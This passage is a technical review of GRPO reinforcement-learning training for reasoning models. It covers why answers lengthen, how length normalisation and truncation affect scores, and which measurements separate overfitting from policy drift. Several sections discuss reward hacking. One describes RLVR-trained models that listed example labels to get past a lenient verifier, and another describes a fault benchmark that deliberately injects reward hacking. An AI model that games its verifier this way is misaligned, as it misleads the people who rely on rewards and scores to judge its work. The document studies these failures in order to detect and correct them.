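Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises the model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 50, a user would say the model has become able to solve it, while Yue and colleagues could say the starting model already could. No finite number of failed attempts can show that the starting model's success rate was zero. A falling Pass@k is good evidence that the model has become less likely to find some solutions, but it doesn't rule out that the model has learned others.

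## Why do answers grow longer and get cut off?

Answers often get longer during GRPO training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's grew throughout its run, and many readers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check its own work. Longer reasoning can solve harder problems, but some of the extra text may be padding, and either can push an answer past the token limit, where it is cut off. A model whose answers are cut off more often can score lower on held-out problems even if it has become better at solving them.

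### When longer answers help

The clearest recent evidence for useful lengthening comes from competitive programming. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, used GRPO to train a 36-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 contest problems. They tested successive checkpoints on 456 other problems, running each program against unit tests. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the average answer length:

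$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log(\text{average tokens})$$

On such a line, every doubling of length adds the same number of points, so going from 35,000 to 70,000 tokens gains no more than going from 17,500 to 35,000.

Zhang and colleagues call this a regularity of their own set-up rather than a universal law. It also doesn't prove that length caused the gains, because each later checkpoint had trained for longer and could have improved in other ways. Accuracy in their ordinary run levelled off at about 33% once answers averaged roughly 70,000 tokens. Another run, which started from a model already trained to judge whether programs were correct, reached about 38% at a similar length. Its accuracy kept improving when they raised the token limit from 90,000 to 120,000, so the old limit had probably been limiting its accuracy.

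*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with different length-control methods and finds that accuracy doesn't rise steadily with length. In some settings, single-try accuracy levelled off or fell as answers got longer, while the most common answer to each problem was right more often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With longer reasoning, it might give the right answer 35% of the time and spread the rest over many different wrong ones. Single-try accuracy would fall by five points, but the most common answer would now be correct.

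### Checking after the answer has appeared

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, looked for added length that doesn't help. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format. A program then went through each rollout sentence by sentence and marked the first point where a verifier could extract the correct answer. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose, and words associated with checking became more common both before and after that point. Only the checks before it could have helped the model find the answer, though some of the later ones may have kept the model from switching to a different answer.

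Wei and colleagues blame GRPO's equal credit for every token, which reinforces the needless checks in a correct rollout along with the reasoning that led to the answer. This makes the checks more common only if correct rollouts contain more of them than wrong ones. Correct rollouts did repeat their final answer more often than wrong rollouts to the same problem, which fits this explanation.

They also tried training the model to stop sooner. Their software cut a rollout's reasoning shortly after the verified answer, had the model write up the result, and scored the edited version higher than the original. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that others had already trained to reason at length, this reduced the average reasoning from 16,739 tokens under ordinary GRPO to 12,545. About a quarter of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, since average accuracy on five benchmarks was 72.3%, compared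 with 71.5% for GRPO. Lengthening isn't inevitable under ordinary GRPO either, which slightly shortened this model's reasoning, from 17,407 tokens to 16,739.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they finally gave. This is an upper estimate of the waste, because a check that finds no mistake may still have been worth making.

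*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after it finds the right answer but still gives that answer, from harmful overthinking, where the model finds the right answer and then abandons it. Only harmful overthinking lowers accuracy when there is no token limit. Verbose overthinking also lowers the score when the limit is 8,192 tokens, because a model that finds the answer after 7,000 tokens and generates another 2,000 checking it is cut off before it writes its final answer.

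### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO's formula may also lengthen answers for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning. The original objective averages over the tokens of each rollout. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, rollout i contributes this to the gradient:

$$g_i=\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

The weight on each token is therefore the advantage divided by the answer's length. For the group of eight with two correct rollouts, the weights are:

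| Rollout | 200 tokens long | 2,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (advantage +1.73) | +0.0087 | +0.00087 |
| Wrong (advantage −0.58) | −0.0029 | −0.00029 |

Training penalises each token of a 200-token wrong answer ten times as heavily as each token of a 2,000-token one, which shifts probability towards longer wrong answers. Training also favours short correct answers over long ones.

Liu and colleagues, who identified this bias, tested their correction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth, and its wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by answer length. The bias isn't unique to GRPO, since Liu and colleagues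 also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

Dividing by length can also shorten answers. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, its shorter lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, so the division pushed it towards listing fewer objects.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) predict in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias will shorten answers when most are correct and lengthen them when most are wrong. They consider it minor in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, but serious in GSPO, the variant that clips whole answers. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO under otherwise identical settings. They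 argue that GSPO shortened the answers because its clipping discards more wrong answers than correct ones, and the remaining correct answers push the model towards shorter ones.

The training problems also affected answer length. With GSPO, answers shrank when the model trained only on a set of visual reasoning problems, but grew when it also trained on DAPO's harder mathematics problems. A change in length alone therefore doesn't show that the loss is faulty.

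### Does GRPO only amplify an existing link?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, argue that GRPO only amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the model's answers already have. Their argument starts from the special token that ends an answer. A finished rollout of L_i tokens has one end token and L_i − 1 others. Reinforcing the end token makes the model more likely to stop, and reinforcing the others makes it more likely to go on. They measure the pressure to lengthen by adding up the advantages of the ordinary tokens and subtracting those of the end tokens:

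$$\Phi=\sum_i\big[(L_i-1)A_i-A_i\big]=\sum_i A_iL_i=G\sigma\,(\bar L_{\text{correct}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}})$$

G is the group size, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and the two L̄ terms are average lengths. The −2A_i terms vanish because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Suppose that in the group of eight, correct answers average 1,200 tokens and wrong ones 1,000. Then Φ is 8 × 0.433 × 200, or 693, and training favours longer answers. If the averages are swapped, Φ is −693 and training favours shorter answers. If they are equal, training favours neither.

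This seems to contradict the Dr. GRPO argument, but the two analyses assume different averaging. Han and colleagues average over all the tokens in a group, as *DAPO* does, so a token's weight doesn't depend on the length of its own answer. If we put the original division by length back into their sum, it becomes

$$\Phi'=-2\sum_i\frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

Suppose both correct answers have 1,100 tokens, three wrong answers have 200, and the other three have 2,000. Correct and wrong answers have the same average length, so Φ is zero. But Φ′ is about +0.013, because dividing by length penalises the end tokens of the short wrong answers most heavily. The original objective can therefore favour longer answers even when correct answers are not longer on average than wrong ones. Φ′ doesn't predict how much longer answers will get, because the sum counts every token equally, including those at points where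 the model was never likely to stop.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, also trace longer answers to the formula, which combines equal credit for every token with division by length. They reject the idea that longer answers show a growing ability to reflect and backtrack. Han and colleagues' calculation also includes equal credit, but under their assumptions equal credit can't start the growth unless correct answers are longer than incorrect ones, though it can sustain growth once it has started.

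Researchers also disagree about the link between length and correctness. Han and colleagues conclude that a model can't gain from writing more unless longer answers are more often correct. But length can correlate with correctness without causing it. If correct rollouts are longer because they contain needless checks, as Wei and colleagues' results suggest, GRPO will still reinforce those checks.

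Changing the reward can encourage padding more directly. Han and colleagues' method uses a second model to find the first mistake in a wrong answer, and can give credit to the text before that mistake. Compared with giving no extra credit, giving full credit raised the average answer length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. The researchers suspect the model learned to extend the safe early part of an answer before attempting the difficult steps.

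### The drawbacks of averaging over all tokens

Averaging over all tokens removes the bias that Liu and colleagues found, but creates another by tying the influence of correct and wrong answers to their lengths, as *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose the two correct answers have 500 tokens each and the six wrong ones have 1,000 each. The correct answers contribute 2 × 1.73 × 500, or 1,730, and the wrong ones 6 × 0.58 × 1,000, or about 3,460. The push away from wrong answers is then twice as strong as the push towards correct ones. Averaging within each answer would make the two equal.

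*EviRover* (2026) points out that a single long answer can also dominate an update. If one answer in a group of eight has 10,000 tokens and the others have 1,000 each, the long one supplies 59% of the tokens. The group's effective sample size, usually calculated as one over the sum of the squared shares, is then only 2.7 answers.

Huang and colleagues' alternative averages over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. They compared all three rules in 500-step runs with DAPO's version of GRPO. The table shows average percent accuracy on six benchmarks, at its peak and at the last step.

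| Model and training set | Average per answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Averaging over all tokens gave the largest score drop in every row, though part of each drop comes from using the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint. These scores can't show whether the runs regressed or collapsed, because that distinction depends on the training reward.

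Huang and colleagues argue that averaging over all tokens works better when lengths vary widely, because averaging per answer then gives too little weight to long answers. They expect averaging per answer to work better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. The peaks broadly fit this account, since lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the length gap between correct and wrong answers was larger for Qwen3-1.7B. However, averaging per answer also finished ahead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems, which fits less well.

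### How truncation lowers a test score

Whatever makes answers longer, more of them may hit the token limit. If a share c of answers hits it, a share f of the finished answers is right, and the test counts unfinished answers as wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-c)\,f$$

With invented numbers for two checkpoints:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that hit the limit | 2% | 15% |
| Finished answers that are right | 70% | 74% |
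| Test accuracy | 68.6% | 62.9% |

Test accuracy falls by 5.7 points even though a larger share of the finished answers is correct. If the training reward stays level or rises, this is a held-out regression.

Training reward may not reflect a fall in test scores if training allows more tokens than the test. With a training limit of 16,000 tokens and a test limit of 8,000, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets full reward in training and nothing on the test. The same can happen if the logged average reward excludes unfinished answers, in which case it would rise here from 70% to 74%. Even with the same limit and scoring, harder test problems may lead to longer answers, which reach the limit more often. Rerunning the test with a larger limit can show how much of the fall comes from truncation.

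The rise from 70% to 74% might not be an improvement, because finished answers are a biased sample. Suppose a model that always finished would get 90% of 50 easy problems and 50% of 50 hard ones right, for an average of 70%. Now suppose 30% of its answers to the hard problems hit the length limit, regardless of whether they would have been right. Of the 85 answers that finish, 62.5 are right on average, or 73.5%. The average rises only because hard problems make up a smaller share of the finished answers.

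*Know When to Stop* (2026) analyses 960 answers by a 4-billion-parameter model to the AIME 2024 problems and finds that accuracy fell steadily as answers got longer. A token limit would therefore mostly remove answers that were less likely to be right. Length may not have caused the mistakes, since harder problems tend to need longer answers. But among answers of similar length, the wrong ones contained more unproductive self-reflection, such as repeated derivations, so some of the extra text probably didn't help.

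### Rising truncation as a warning

Khatri and colleagues often saw truncation increase in runs that became unstable. With 768 answers per update, runs in which 10% to 15% of answers hit the length limit typically deteriorated and didn't recover without intervention. Their extended GRPO run was one example.

The more stable recipe, ScaleRL, kept the truncation rate below 5% for more than 90% of the 8-billion-parameter model's training. With 2,048 answers per update, the rate occasionally approached 7%, but training stayed stable. Training also stayed stable in a run with a limit of about 34,000 tokens, where the rate briefly reached about 4%.

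Truncation reduces the number of usable answers in each update, which Khatri and colleagues suggest is why it does harm, but this can't be the whole explanation. Losing 15% of 768 answers leaves 653, yet ScaleRL reached almost the same fitted ceiling with 512 answers per update (0.605) as with 768 (0.610). The loss may matter more because it falls mainly on hard problems. Truncation may also be a symptom, since a model that repeats itself endlessly will hit any length limit. Truncation is a useful warning either way, but the 10% figure comes from one group's set-up, and a sustained rise in another run may matter at a lower rate.

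### Should unfinished answers count as wrong?

Most training software scores an unfinished answer as wrong. Yu and colleagues argued in *DAPO* that this adds noise to the reward, because sound reasoning can be penalised just for being long. Masking unfinished answers, which leaves them out of the update, made their training more stable and improved accuracy.

The objection to masking is that it removes the pressure to finish. Han and colleagues' calculation assumes that every answer ends by itself, and they note that the penalty for overlong answers helps to limit length in ordinary GRPO. Their own method could have given credit to a long answer that contained no mistakes but didn't finish, so they treat the whole of any overlong answer as wrong. They consider this rule necessary for stable training.

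Masking can even favour unfinished answers over finished wrong ones. Take a group of eight with two correct answers, four finished wrong answers and two unfinished ones:

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Correct | Finished but wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask after calculating advantages | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Remove before calculating advantages | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

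With either form of masking, a finished wrong answer gets a penalty and an unfinished one gets none. On problems the model usually gets wrong, this can shift probability towards answers that never end. This effect is inferred from the incentives rather than measured, and its importance depends on how many answers are unfinished.

The pressure to finish can be weak even without masking. Under the original per-answer average, a wrong answer that runs to a 20,000-token limit is penalised a hundredth as much per token as a 200-token one. Averaging over all tokens removes this dilution, so counting unfinished answers as wrong should then restrain length more strongly.

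The strength of each side's case therefore depends on what the unfinished answers contain. Scoring them as wrong mainly adds noise if most are sound solutions that needed a few more tokens, but if most are repetition without progress, it discourages something the team would want to stop.

Some teams use a compromise between a full penalty for overlong answers and none. Zhang and colleagues draw the limit for each answer at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, so a correct answer of 75,000 tokens earns the reward half the time. The expected reward for a correct answer therefore falls gradually with length, instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at a single token. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so the random limit adds no penalty for long, unsuccessful attempts at hard problems. In their runs, accuracy rose faster with answer length than it did under a fixed limit.

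Khatri and colleagues instead interrupt the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, with a phrase prompting the model to give its final answer. The model can then usually finish, so the verifier has an answer to score. Replacing the interruptions with a penalty on overlong correct answers did not improve results.

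## Which measurements tell overfitting from drift?

A training reward and a benchmark score are hard to compare because they are measured on different problems, which may come from different sources, and the test may use another prompt, token limit, temperature or verifier. Any of these differences could explain why the reward rises while the benchmark score falls. A team can find out which one does by changing them one at a time and scoring the same checkpoints after each change.

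### Four scores for each checkpoint

The training reward and the reported benchmark score differ in three ways, and the team changes them one at a time. It first scores the model on training problems under training settings, then on fresh problems from the same source, then on the benchmark's problems, and finally on those problems under the benchmark's usual settings. The table gives invented scores, in percent, for two checkpoints from one run.

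| Score | Problems | Settings | Step 200 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training problems | Training | 60 | 75 |
| Fresh | Unseen, same source | Training | 58 | 66 |
| Benchmark | Target benchmark | Training | 40 | 42 |
| Reported | Target benchmark | As reported | 42 | 36 |

The distance between the training score and the reported score is the sum of three gaps:

$$S_{\text{train}}-S_{\text{report}}=(S_{\text{train}}-S_{\text{fresh}})+(S_{\text{fresh}}-S_{\text{bench}})+(S_{\text{bench}}-S_{\text{report}})$$

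| Gap | Step 200 | Step 600 | Growth | What growth indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to fresh | 2 | 9 | 7 | Overfitting |
| Fresh to benchmark | 18 | 24 | 6 | Poor transfer |
| Benchmark to reported | −2 | 6 | 8 | Behaviour that the test settings punish |
| Total | 18 | 39 | 21 | |

The reported fall of 6 points comes entirely from the evaluation settings, which lowered the later checkpoint's score by 8 points more than the earlier one's. Under the training settings, the model gained 2 points on the same benchmark. The model did overfit somewhat, since its training score rose by 15 points and its score on fresh problems by only 8. Someone who saw only the training and reported scores might therefore blame the fall on memorised problems.

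A growing gap between the fresh and benchmark scores is a regression only if the benchmark score also falls. In this example it didn't fall, and the gap grew because the model improved faster on problems like the ones it trained on.

Policy drift doesn't correspond to any single gap, but it is least likely to appear in the first, between training problems and fresh problems from the same source. A habit that spreads to everything the model writes should affect both sets about equally. For example, a habit of rounding answers might lower only the score on a benchmark with fractional answers. A habit of writing longer answers would widen the last gap if the test has a lower token limit than training.

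The team should compute the training score from saved checkpoints, because the logged reward may leave out filtered problems. It should set the fresh problems aside at random before training, as Khatri and colleagues did, and apply the same difficulty filter to them. It should also remove near-copies of training problems from the fresh set, because a model that has memorised a problem may get its near-copy right, which would hide the overfitting. Measuring growth in a gap takes more problems than measuring a single score, because the growth combines the sampling error of four scores.

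Several settings usually change at once in the last gap, so the team should separate their effects too. Suppose a larger token limit leaves the reported score at 42 for the step-200 checkpoint but raises it from 36 to 41 for the step-600 checkpoint. Truncation then accounts for 5 of the 8 points, and the prompt, the decoding and the verifier together account for the other 3. This split can depend on the order in which the settings are changed, so it is worth trying more than one order. For instance, a larger limit helps only if the verifier can read the answers that now finish.

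Changing a single setting can reverse a result. Verma describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that beat its base model by 16.7 points with greedy decoding. With thinking mode on, in which the model reasons at length before answering, it scored 23.6 points below the base model, averaged over four seeds.

Jayadas and colleagues removed some of these differences. Their training code imports the prompt template, the parser and the scorer from the evaluation code, so formatting can't explain a gap between training and test scores. But they still trained on sampled answers and tested with greedy decoding. Their test average also combines MuSiQue, the training source, with six other benchmarks. The MuSiQue score on its own would be close to a fresh score, and the other six measure transfer.

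### Follow-up tests

If the last gap grew, the team can rerun both checkpoints with a token limit at least as large as the one in training. If the later checkpoint's truncated answers now finish and are right, the limit caused the fall. If they finish but are wrong, the model was already failing on those problems. If they reach the new limit too, the model is probably repeating itself, and a larger limit won't help.

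A second verifier, run on the saved answers, can detect a change of format. It should also score the training rollouts, because the four scores may not reveal a faulty reward. If the same faulty verifier grades the training, fresh and benchmark answers, all three scores can rise together while the reported score falls. That drop then looks like the result of a harmless difference in settings.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows how the reward and the share of correct answers can move in opposite directions. If the verifier accepts a share p of all answers, a share q of the accepted ones is wrong, and the verifier never rejects a right answer, then

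$$\text{share correct}=p\,(1-q)$$

Suppose the share of answers that are accepted, p, rises from 60% to 70%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up by ten points, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 54% to 49%. The training logs contain p but not q, so someone has to estimate q from a sample of accepted answers at each checkpoint.

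#### Altered training problems

If the gap between training and fresh scores grew, altered versions of the training problems can test for memorisation. In the earlier problem, someone buys three books at 6 dollars each with a 50-dollar note, and the right change is 32 dollars. If the books cost 7 dollars each instead, the right change is 29 dollars. A model that still answers 32 has probably learned to link the wording to the old answer.

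Altering a problem can also make it harder, so the team should alter the fresh problems in the same way. Suppose the changes lower accuracy from 75% to 61% on training problems and from 66% to 63% on fresh ones. Then about 11 of the 14 points lost on training problems come from something specific to those problems. If both sets lose the same amount, the model is generally fragile but hasn't memorised particular answers.

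In some tasks, the team can test an existing answer on an altered problem without sampling a new answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) does this for tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepted these lists. The paper tests the same output on a logically equivalent task, such as one with the objects renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of labels fails. In controlled training runs, training with the ordinary verifier produced these shortcuts, and adding the equivalent tasks to the verifier eliminated them.

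Memorisation may also show in how similar a model's answers to the same problem are. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sample several answers to a problem and count the edits needed to turn each answer into the one most like it. They divide each count by the length of the longer answer, then average the smallest results. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps, the count of symbolic reasoning fragments recurring across answers to the same problem rose from 856 at step 50 to 4,673 at step 200 on training problems, and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones.

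Answers to unseen problems also became more alike, so similarity alone shows only that the model has lost variety. The difference between training and unseen problems is a weak sign of memorisation. Across eight models, a randomly chosen training problem had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen unseen one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the four publicly released models, the unseen problems came from other sources, such as AIME, so part of the difference could reflect the type of problem. The test is more useful for comparing two large sets than for judging a single problem.

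#### Pass@k and lists of lost problems

Pass@k curves help show whether the model has stopped finding solutions or just finds them less often. If Pass@1 falls but Pass@64 holds, the model can still find correct answers, which suggests a change of format, length or style. If Pass@1 holds but Pass@64 falls, lost variety is more likely. In Verma's runs, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered best-of-64 accuracy by about three.

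The team can compute the whole curve from one set of answers. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers out of 64, for example, Pass@8 is 42%.

Listing the problems gained and lost between two checkpoints lets someone read the answers and look for a pattern. If most of the lost problems have fractional answers or need long solutions, one change in behaviour probably explains them. If the losses have no pattern and the model gained nearly as many problems as it lost, chance is a more likely explanation. Testing the earlier checkpoint twice shows how many problems it seems to lose when nothing has changed.

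#### KL on unrelated prompts

The team can look for drift directly by measuring the KL divergence between the starting model and each checkpoint on prompts unrelated to the training task, such as requests for summaries. A model can memorise answers to its training problems without changing much on these prompts. If the divergence is high there too, training has changed the model's general behaviour.

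That still doesn't show the change did harm. In Rottman and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold increase in KL divergence left accuracy almost unchanged, so the team should also score some unrelated tasks. The case for drift is strongest if divergence on unrelated prompts grows, accuracy on unrelated tasks falls, and the benchmark score falls at about the same time, while the training and fresh scores stay close together.

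### How reliable are the logged signals?

All these tests take computing time, so it would help if the training logs showed when they are needed. Verma reports that warning signs appear in most failed runs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. But these are signs of collapse. The reward doesn't break in a held-out regression, so a signal that comes early enough to catch a collapse can still come too late to catch a regression.

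**Entropy** is often the earliest signal. In the collapses that Verma describes, it fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05, typically between steps 20 and 50, before the text visibly got worse. As a starting point, Verma suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. This rule would have raised false alarms in Jin and colleagues' experiments, where GRPO runs with two and four updates per batch ended with entropy near 0.02 but were about as accurate as the run that ended at 0.54.

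*Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models training with a closed formula, treats a fall in entropy as comparatively harmless after the reward has levelled off and as dangerous before that. The danger is that the formula stops describing the run, which isn't the same as a loss of held-out accuracy. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the entropy disappeared in the same early updates that produced most of the accuracy gain, so an alarm triggered by early falls in entropy would go off in many successful runs.

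Aphale and Liu measure a fine-tuned checkpoint's entropy before GRPO begins and flag the checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18. They report that this flags the checkpoints with 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 passes of fine-tuning, but the 1.9-pass checkpoint had the highest Pass@10 in their larger test. They do not flag the 3.8-pass checkpoint, although its peak Pass@10 was the second lowest and its average entropy of 0.171 is also below the cutoff. They expect the ordering to carry over to other models, but not the cutoff.

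Setting an entropy floor as a fraction of the run's own starting entropy allows for differences between models, though someone still has to choose the fraction. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages the entropy over the first few updates and applies a penalty when entropy later drops below a fixed fraction of that average.

**KL divergence** from the reference model can rise because of drift, useful learning or a software fault. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) demonstrates the effect of a software fault. KL divergence rose when the researchers lowered the precision of one number in the calculation of the sampled tokens' probabilities, without changing the data or configuration.

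KL can also look normal in a run that has failed. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in five stages, with KL measured from the preceding stage's model instead of the original one. In the fifth stage, KL jumped to 0.742 and the four rollouts for each problem became nearly identical. By the end of the stage, KL was 0.055, the lowest final value of the five stages, and entropy was close to its highest. The gradient norm was a clearer sign of trouble, averaging 0.004 late in that stage compared with at least 0.16 in the others.

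Averaging log-ratios can also hide a shift, because positive and negative values cancel out. To avoid this, *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) averages their squares, which also gives large shifts more weight. The paper uses this measure to decide whether stored rollouts are still close enough to the current policy to train on again.

**Answer length** alone is a poor signal, because longer reasoning can help. Tokens per correct answer is more informative. In the padding Verma describes, this figure rose while correctness stayed level, typically over steps 100 to 200. But it would also rise if the model started solving harder problems that need longer solutions.

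**The truncation rate** is easier to interpret, and in Khatri and colleagues' runs a rate above 10% usually came before a deterioration. von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, recommends comparing the rewards of truncated and finished answers. Comparing answers to the same problem is fairer, because hard problems tend to produce longer answers and so create a difference even in a healthy run. Truncation can also affect the logged entropy, because Hugging Face's trainer leaves out the tokens of truncated answers if the team masks them. Answers that repeat endlessly would then disappear from the average just as they became common.

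**The spread of rewards or advantages** shows how much GRPO has left to learn from. Von Csefalvay considers the standard deviation of rewards within groups the most important GRPO signal, and says that Hugging Face's trainer logs it as "reward_std". But according to Hugging Face's current documentation, that figure covers the whole batch. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible for rewards of 0 and 1, but GRPO has nothing to learn from because the rewards within each group are identical. The trainer separately logs the share of groups with identical rewards, which would show this problem.

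Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, an overview of a book chapter, recommends the standard deviation of the advantages instead. Because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, the advantages in every group with mixed rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Over the whole batch, the figure is just the square root of the share of mixed groups, so it is 0.5 when a quarter of the groups are mixed. It doesn't show whether the model solved or failed the remaining problems. A low value can also be a false alarm. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model that had zero loss on 70% of its steps but learned steadily on the others.

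**The gradient norm** detects unstable updates, but it can rise well after a regression has begun. In *RLoop*, it began to grow explosively about 150 steps before the reward collapsed and roughly 300 steps after AIME accuracy had peaked. A norm near zero suggests that most groups have identical rewards. A normal value doesn't prove that the model is learning from the reward, because the KL penalty also produces a gradient. According to the Manning overview, this penalty can become the main gradient signal when rewards vanish, and can then contribute to a collapse.

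Verma combines several signals in one lookup table. If the reward is flat and few groups have identical rewards, Verma advises waiting, because in Verma's runs the curves trailed the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. If the reward is flat and most groups have identical rewards, Verma advises changing the problems or the reward, unless the held-out score is still improving. If the reward is rising while the held-out score falls, Verma diagnoses reward hacking, but overfitting, drift and a mismatch in settings can all produce the same two curves.

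Verma also suggests estimating the lag by shifting one curve until it correlates best with the other. This works poorly when both curves rise steadily, because they then correlate well at almost any shift.

### Symptoms and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises, fresh score stalls or falls | Overfitting | Altered training problems, with altered fresh ones for comparison |
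| Training and fresh scores rise, benchmark score falls under training settings | Policy drift | Types of problem lost; KL and accuracy on unrelated tasks |
| Benchmark score falls only under reported settings | Truncation, format, decoding or prompt | Change one setting at a time |
| Reward rises, but a second verifier finds no improvement in the same rollouts | Faulty reward or verifier | Check a sample of accepted answers |
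| Pass@1 holds, Pass@k falls | Lost variety, or fewer lucky guesses | Count solution strategies among soundly reasoned answers |
| More answers hit the token limit | Harder reasoning, padding or endless repetition | Raise the limit and read how the answers end |
| Reward is flat and most groups have identical rewards | Problems too easy or too hard | Count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately |
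| Reward and held-out score fall together | Unstable updates, or a mismatch between sampling and training software | Compare both programs' probabilities for the same tokens and weights |
| Scores jump between neighbouring checkpoints | Sampling error | Test one checkpoint twice |

*Plumbline* (2026), which describes an AI agent that traces failures in language model training, offers a sensible order for such tests. At each stage, the agent picks the test that takes the fewest resources and could rule out its current hypothesis. Once it has a likely cause, the agent reruns the failed job with one change to confirm it. For a suspected regression, that means rescoring saved answers first, then sampling new ones, and retraining only at the end.

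The other tests show where the model fails, but a rerun can help show why. A team that suspects memorisation could repeat the run with enough new problems that none is used twice, changing nothing else. Runs that differ only in their random seed can end several points apart, so one rerun may not be enough to identify the cause.

### Tests on runs with known faults

The best way to check a diagnostic is to try it on runs with known faults. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a collection of such runs called RFT-FaultBench. They trained models on an arithmetic task and deliberately introduced one of 16 types of fault, including reward hacking, entropy collapse and overlong answers. The collection has 320 runs with obvious faults, 448 with subtle ones and 11 healthy runs. Their detector compares each run's logged signals, such as reward, KL, entropy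 and answer length, with a profile of healthy runs.

The detector found 79% of the obvious faults and 59% of the subtle ones. Its score for naming the fault, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels, was 86% for obvious faults and 42% for subtle ones. Without the healthy profile, the detector found 12% of the obvious faults and 1% of the subtle ones. Few teams have several healthy runs of the same set-up to compare with.

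False alarms are a bigger problem than the paper's precision of 99.6% suggests. With so many faulty runs and only 11 healthy ones, that precision corresponds to one false alarm among the healthy runs. That is a rate of about 9%, though 11 runs are too few to estimate it precisely. If only ten runs in a hundred were faulty, a detector with these rates would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about eight of the 90 healthy ones, so about half of its alarms would be false.

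The results may also overstate how well the detector works, because Zhang, Jia and colleagues kept only the runs whose logs contained the expected signs of the fault. Some of the faults involve value estimates, which GRPO doesn't use.

The larger limitation for separating overfitting from drift is that none of the 16 faults is memorisation. The runs averaged 20 steps for obvious faults and 36 for subtle ones, far fewer than in the runs where researchers have reported overfitting. Real causes can also coexist, as in the invented example where all three gaps grew at once, and a detector that gives each run a single label can't describe that.

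Diagnostic rules learned from one set of programs can also fail on others. In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) trained a classifier to name four types of fault from the training curves of 38 ordinary deep-learning programs. Its accuracy was 46.9% when the same programs appeared in its training and test data, but 27.9% on new programs, where guessing would give 25%. These were small networks trained without reinforcement learning, so the numbers don't apply directly to GRPO. But entropy or KL cutoffs could easily fail in the same way, and no published threshold is known to carry over from one language model to another.

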